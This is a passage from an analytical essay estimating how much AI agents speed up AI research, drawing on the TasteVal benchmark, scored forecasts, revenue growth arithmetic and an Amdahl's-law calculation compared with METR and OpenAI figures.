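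*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this kind of judgment by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

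If that advantage carried over to a company's whole research program, it would be like having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. Using Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute, research input would rise 1.7-fold without new chips. This is larger than the gain implied by OpenAI's survey, and it affects the part of research that extra labor can't speed up.

The gain may not carry over well to work inside AI companies. Eight tasks are a small sample, and the experts were recruits working on unfamiliar problems, not researchers who had spent years on a company's own models. Judgment about large runs is also hard to test because each run costs so much. Companies may not be using the ability much, given how little high-level planning OpenAI's agents did in August.

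Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This gain seems like it can be reinvested in further research, but it has a limit. If an expert needs 20 experiments to settle a question and a perfect researcher would need only one, choosing experiments better can reduce the number needed by at most a factor of 20. After that, progress depends on reducing the computing each experiment needs or buying more computers.

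### Why surprised forecasters don't settle it

AI capabilities have risen faster than most people expected, which might suggest that faster engineering is already feeding back into AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Forecasters with strong track records and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

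A forecast can be too low for many reasons. One forecaster might have been right that AI would not speed up research but underestimated how much companies would spend on chips. Another might have predicted overall progress correctly but misjudged how hard a particular test was. Company leaders may have come closest because they knew their own spending plans, or because optimism happened to be right this time. To learn anything about feedback, one would need separate forecasts of compute, staff and progress, and would then check whether progress exceeded what the compute and staff forecasts implied.

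AI companies' combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth rate rises. The forecasters with strong track records expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more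 of the total each year.

The same can happen to an index that tracks the best model from any company, if a faster-improving developer overtakes a slower one. Revenue also pays for chips, so even when AI's success does cause progress, the reason may be larger budgets rather than faster engineers.

### A rough estimate with Amdahl's law

The following estimate of how much agents' work should speed up AI progress is only an illustration, because nobody has published the share of research time that AI has taken over. Suppose the share is 40%, roughly the success rate that OpenAI reports for tasks of two to eight hours. This is generous, since researchers do not hand over everything they do. Suppose also that waiting for experiments takes up a third of a research project, and that software research used to provide half of all progress and growth in compute the other half.

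| Speed-up of | If checking takes no time | If checking takes a quarter of the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own work | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| Whole projects, including waiting | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| Overall progress in capability | 1.18 | 1.13 |

On these assumptions, AI makes capability rise only 13% to 18% faster, even though researchers do their own work about 1.5 times as fast. The first row is close to the 1.67 implied by the headcount answer in OpenAI's survey. The last row may explain DeepMind's steady trend, because a change of that size is easy to miss in an index. The confidence interval on METR's estimate for Anthropic is several times as wide as that change.

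The estimate is much harder to reconcile with METR's central figure. If AI made Anthropic's software progress 2.4 times as fast, and a third of each project's original time was waiting that AI did not shorten, AI must have removed about 88% of the researchers' own work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life." If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low figure that would not surprise METR, AI need only have removed about half of the work, which is close to OpenAI's success rates.

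Amdahl's law could also underestimate the speed-up, because it treats research as a fixed set of tasks. A researcher with ten agents can try ideas that nobody would have had time for, and a model that chooses experiments well also reduces the time spent waiting for them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. For the fall of 2026, though, an overall speed-up closer to 1.3 than to 2 fits more of the evidence. It is consistent with the amount of work that OpenAI's agents complete and with Kwa's calculation, which implies one of 1.25 to 1.4 if compute provides half of progress. It is also close to METR's result of 1.4 with all developers included.
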